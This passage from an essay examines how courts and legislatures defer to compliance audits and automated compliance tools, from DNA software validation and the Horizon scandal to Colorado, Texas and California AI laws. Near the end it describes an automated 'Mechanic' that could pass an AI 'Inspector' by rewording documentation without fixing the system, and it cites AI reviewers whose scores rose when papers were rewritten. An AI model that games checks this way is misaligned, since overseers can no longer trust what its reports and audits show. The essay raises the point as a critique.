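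*U.S. v. Anderson* is closer to the employment cases. When federal judges decide whether to admit scientific evidence, one factor they consider is whether standards control how people use the technique. The court found that the software complied with the relevant standards and that this factor "weighs in favor of admissibility". In Edelman's scheme, the court at least treated compliance as relevant. This would count as deference if the judge never asked what a laboratory has to do to comply.

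Jin and colleagues examined that question for ASB 018, a standard for validating this software. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board, which published the standard in 2020, follows rules meant to keep any one interest group from dominating its work.

### Five audits that met the standard

The researchers found five validation reports, all for STRmix, in the only central public repository they knew of. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. Since 91 American laboratories use the program, there should be about a hundred such reports.

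They listed every action that ASB 018 says a laboratory "shall" take, chose the most lenient reading wherever the wording was unclear, and looked in each report for passages that could satisfy these requirements. They then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve, from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared the reports with those aims. All five reports could pass as compliant but fell short of the aims.

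The most serious gap is that none of the five reports used the errors it found to limit the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse. The factsheet describes validation as a way to establish the range of DNA profiles on which a laboratory can use the program effectively. One report advised analysts to "exhibit caution". Maryland's report recorded false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but had not said beforehand what rate would be too high.

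The tests also left out much of the analyst's part. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. In one of the New York studies, analysts made their own estimates and underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Some of the false negatives came from those samples. The same report said that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results, but the laboratory had not tested this.

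Maryland used one four-person mixture to measure how much the ratio changes when the software analyses the same sample again. New York's later study used eight mixtures of two to five people for the same purpose. Neither report explained why its sample was large enough.

The wording of ASB 018 permits all of this. A laboratory must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors, but a few sentences are enough to do both. It must test samples that represent its intended casework, but it does not have to write down what that casework is. The researchers therefore had to accept a general claim that the software was fit for purpose.

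Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's mentions it. Laboratories could apparently comply without changing their practices, and Jin and colleagues ask whether the standard was written to improve those practices or to legitimise them. Edelman found the same sequence in employment law.

The software's developer also appears to have taken part in the checks. Colorado's report opens with a memo recording that ESR, which developed STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. ESR's copyright notice appears on that report and on New York's earlier one, and several laboratories used the developer's reporting template. ASB 018 doesn't forbid this involvement, which gives the developer a way to influence the outcome of the checks. But the study did not compare developer-run validations with others, so it can't establish that the developer's influence made any difference.

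The study has other limits. Five reports are too few to represent a hundred, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of them. Two of its authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software, so they know it well but have a professional interest in the dispute. The study also didn't try to show that any likelihood ratio presented in court was wrong.

Still, an uninformative audit may serve a laboratory better in court than a careful one. In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, judges excluded the laboratories' evidence because of limits set by the laboratories' own studies. If a laboratory's report sets no limits, the judge has none to enforce. A judge could remove that advantage by refusing results from any laboratory that has not stated its limits.

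DNA analysis would be unusually easy to backcheck. An outside body could mix DNA from known volunteers, send the samples to laboratories as ordinary casework, and see what the analysts and software together conclude.

### The English presumption that computers work

English courts go further than the judge in *Anderson*, because they presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, and courts have since applied an older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments.

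The presumption helped the Post Office to prosecute the sub-postmasters who ran its branches. Its accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. Post Office auditors counted a branch's cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. If the cash fell short, the sub-postmaster could face charges of theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of which the Post Office brought itself.

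A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's errors. Lawyers for the sub-postmaster Seema Misra asked repeatedly for such records before a jury convicted her in 2010. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the system's problems. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

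Restoring section 69 would probably not have prevented this. The House of Lords had ruled in 1993 that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could vouch for them, so the Post Office could have met the requirement with a witness who knew little about Horizon's code. A duty to hand over the system's error logs before trial would have helped defendants much more.

In Horizon, the auditors were checking the sub-postmasters, who had no influence over the software and suffered from its mistakes, so it was not a case of capture. But the presumption would also protect a captured AI auditor, because anyone challenging its findings would first need evidence of a fault, and the firm and its vendor would hold most of that evidence.

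In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption for criminal cases. It proposed distinguishing specialised software such as Horizon from everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs, since requiring proof for every text message would slow thousands of trials for little benefit. The call for evidence closed that April.

### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

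Judges created the English presumption, and Parliament left it in place almost by default. Some American legislators have deliberately written deference into AI statutes. A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if the firm meets a stated condition. A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because it only requires the other side to prove its case against the firm.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets things like a job, a loan or a home. If the attorney general sued, a company that had complied with the relevant section of the act and any further rules would have "a rebuttable presumption" that it had used reasonable care.

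For a company using such a system, complying meant:

- adopting a risk management policy that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as those of the American standards institute NIST or the international body ISO;
- completing an impact assessment every year, either itself or through a contractor;
- reviewing each system every year to ensure that it was not causing discrimination;
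- notifying people about the system, and giving those it turned down an explanation and a chance to appeal.

No outside auditor had to confirm any of this. Most of the list consists of documents and procedures of the kind employers had offered judges in discrimination cases for decades. The yearly review is different because it concerns what the system does to people. The statute would have left judges to decide whether a review was adequate without giving them a standard, so a strict judge could have denied the presumption to a company whose review was superficial, while a deferential one could have accepted a signed form.

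The attorney general could have tightened the terms, because the act let that office make rules on the presumption and on which frameworks to recognise (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, and on 27 April 2026 a judge temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The attorney general said he would not enforce the act that summer, Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

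The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), so a presumption about that duty would now have no purpose. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone the decision goes against can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", which companies must offer only as far as is commercially reasonable.

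The definition of that review comes closest in these statutes to banning deference to the software. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must be someone who "does not default to the system output". A company could still appear to comply while giving the reviewer only two minutes per case. Regulators could look for this by checking how often reviewers overrule the software and how long they take.

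Colorado has repealed the presumption, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that businesses will still look to AI governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care under the new law. Edelman described lawyers similarly reassuring employers about grievance procedures before any statute mentioned them. If companies adopt the frameworks on this advice and later cite them in court, judges may come to accept them as evidence of care even though the legislature removed the presumption.

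### Texas's defence and California's certifiers

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence only if it discovered its own violation. One accepted way to do so is an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Lawyers often describe the Act more broadly, as protecting any company that follows NIST's framework.

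The Texas defence protects a company for finding a problem, whereas Colorado's presumption protected it for having the required programme. The Texas incentive is better because a review that never finds anything gives the company no protection. But the company still runs the review, and a company that discovers a violation only after the attorney general starts asking questions could try to claim that its own review found it. A regulator would need dated records to check that claim. The defence also matters less than it would have in Colorado, because the Texas act bans only intentional discrimination, which is hard to prove.

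The original version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage if a private body had certified their models. The attorney general could have designated the certifying bodies and withdrawn the designation from any that did the job badly. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

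Of the three designs, this one depends most on keeping the checker honest. A certificate that reduces damages in an injury lawsuit could be worth much more than a pollution report in Gujarat, so developers would have a stronger reason to seek a lenient certifier. The attorney general could remove a bad certifier but would need retests to identify one, as with licensing for frontier evaluators. Injured people would have a reason to pay for retests, but the legal protection would make their lawsuits harder to win and so less likely to uncover a bad certificate.

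### Rules that wait for automation

Other proposals would give legal weight to compliance software itself. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O’Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to lower the cost of regulation by taking over much of the work of testing models, writing transparency reports and monitoring incidents. A rule that would cripple a small company today might then cost it little, so legislators could pass the rule now and have it take effect only once the software exists.

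They call this an automatability trigger. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, AI models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. At present, finding out whether a model can do this takes a lot of expert labour. The law would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary determined that an automated test met these conditions, whose figures are only illustrative:

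- it wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of the models that the law doesn't cover, and misses no more than 1 percent of those it does;
- it costs no more than 10,000 dollars per model and is available to every regulated firm on fair terms;
- it produces a summary that a person can easily review.

Even a test this good would need the human review. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The test would find nearly all 10 but would also flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly half its alarms would be false. The miss rate is less certain than it looks, because a developer who wants to avoid the law may build a model that differs from the ones used to measure that rate. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that someone could also use the automated test as a training signal to make a model more capable of designing pathogens.

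The trigger has another drawback, which they acknowledge. If dangerous models arrive before the software that can test them, the law will take effect too late. Companies that don't want the rule would also have little reason to help build that software, though vendors would have a market for it.

Under their second proposal, a firm that properly uses an approved compliance system might face fewer inspections, or a court might presume that it had complied. In the strongest version, using the system would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care and would rule out negligence suits. They point out that the EU's AI Act already lets companies rely on approved codes of practice to show that they meet certain obligations.

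To guard against false compliance, O'Keefe and Frazier would withdraw the protection from a firm that gave the system incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it. TD Bank would have lost the protection under this rule, because its software never received most of the bank's transactions. They also say that the software should resist manipulation, and that regulators should be confident it achieves the intended safety in real use before the protection applies.

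But somebody has to discover the missing information, and one of the proposed rewards is less inspection. A regulator that rarely visits approved firms will seldom learn what they left out, so a presumption that is rebuttable in law may be close to conclusive in practice. Granting the presumption but keeping the inspections, some of them random, avoids this problem. A presumption that is conclusive in law is much harder to defend, since it would protect the firm even after an inspector or an injured customer had shown that the system was wrong.

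They also want several competing vendors, so that none can charge too much. But customers who want a quick pass will reward the vendor that gives one, as the market for security reports suggests. Approved vendors would therefore need retesting after every significant update, not just before they enter the market.

### When compliance costs almost nothing

Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will make compliance so cheap that its cost will no longer be a serious objection to most new rules. He argues that AI can wholly or partly automate every supposedly burdensome task in the EU's AI Act, from summarising training data to writing technical documentation. The saving would help small firms as well as large ones.

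Ohm uses "compliance burden" to mean paperwork and due diligence, including work that needs judgment. He leaves out the changes in conduct that a law demands, such as retraining a biased hiring model or not using it, which may cost as much as ever. He also makes an exception for tasks that require people to interact, such as board review or public consultation, and he expects compliance with ambiguous rules to be hard to automate.

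O'Keefe and Frazier agree with much of this but expect more of the cost to remain. They add that predicting lower costs in the future doesn't settle what legislators should do until then.

Ohm warns only briefly about false compliance, saying that ever more complex rules, with AI to answer them, could create "warrens of arbitrage, fraud, and unfair competition". His distinction between paperwork and conduct suggests a more direct problem. If writing an impact assessment becomes nearly free while fixing the system stays expensive, a firm can save money by producing an excellent assessment of a system it hasn't fixed. In the past, a thorough document at least showed that someone had spent time on the subject. Once any firm can generate one in minutes, a court should give it less weight, and statutes like Colorado's 2024 act, which attached a presumption largely to documents, would reward firms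 for doing very little.

Ohm answers doubts about whether AI is reliable enough by arguing that its failure would strengthen the case for regulating it. That may be right, but it doesn't help a judge who has to decide whether a particular AI-written assessment is true.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes a possible fully automated system that makes the risk easier to see. One program, the Inspector, reads information about an AI system and decides whether it complies with the law. If it doesn't, another program, the Mechanic, changes the system and sends it back for another check. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds the system compliant.

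Marino and Lane want the Inspector to avoid passing systems that break the rules, even if that leads to some unnecessary repairs. They warn that it will pass such systems if it receives incomplete or outdated information. Untrusted sources may also supply some of the information, such as where training data came from, and verifying it without direct access is still an open problem.

The cycle could fail even with honest inputs. The Mechanic can edit documentation as well as data, code and models, and it stops when the Inspector passes the system. If rewording a document satisfies the Inspector as well as retraining a model does, the Mechanic has no reason to choose retraining, which is more expensive. Experiments in which rewriting a paper raised an AI reviewer's score suggest that this could happen without any instruction to deceive. A separate Inspector that the Mechanic never consults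 could test the finished system, preferably by running it instead of reading its documentation.

### Deliberate deference and the kind nobody planned

Legislators create a safe harbour deliberately, whereas nobody voted for the deference that Edelman measured. Opponents can argue against a safe harbour before it becomes law, and legislators can attach conditions, set an expiry date or repeal it. Colorado, for example, adopted a presumption and dropped it within two years.

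This is an advantage, but Colorado is weak evidence for it. The legislature removed the presumption as part of a wider retreat under pressure from industry and a lawsuit, not because anyone had found that it protected empty programmes. A safe harbour that has operated for ten years will be harder to repeal, because firms will have spent money to qualify for it and vendors and auditors will earn their living from it.

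Even under a statute, a judge also has to decide whether a firm "complied", "substantially complied" or "properly" used an approved system, and may again defer to the system in a way legislators didn't plan. Legislators could make this less likely by tying protection to something a court can check, such as the results of random retests. It would also help to require firms to hand over the system's settings and error records, which the Horizon defendants needed, when someone challenges its findings.

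As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI-generated audit can prove that a firm complied with the law. The closest decision Ohm discusses is from Hamburg, where a photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiles lists of online images for training AI. German law allows automated copying for data mining unless the owner has objected in "machine readable" form. The court reasoned that ordinary written terms of service could count, since AI systems can now read them. LAION won under an exception for scientific research, so this reasoning did not decide the case.

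The Hamburg court's reasoning would require companies to use AI to find out their legal obligations. It does not settle whether a company would be liable if its AI misread the terms and reported that copying was allowed.
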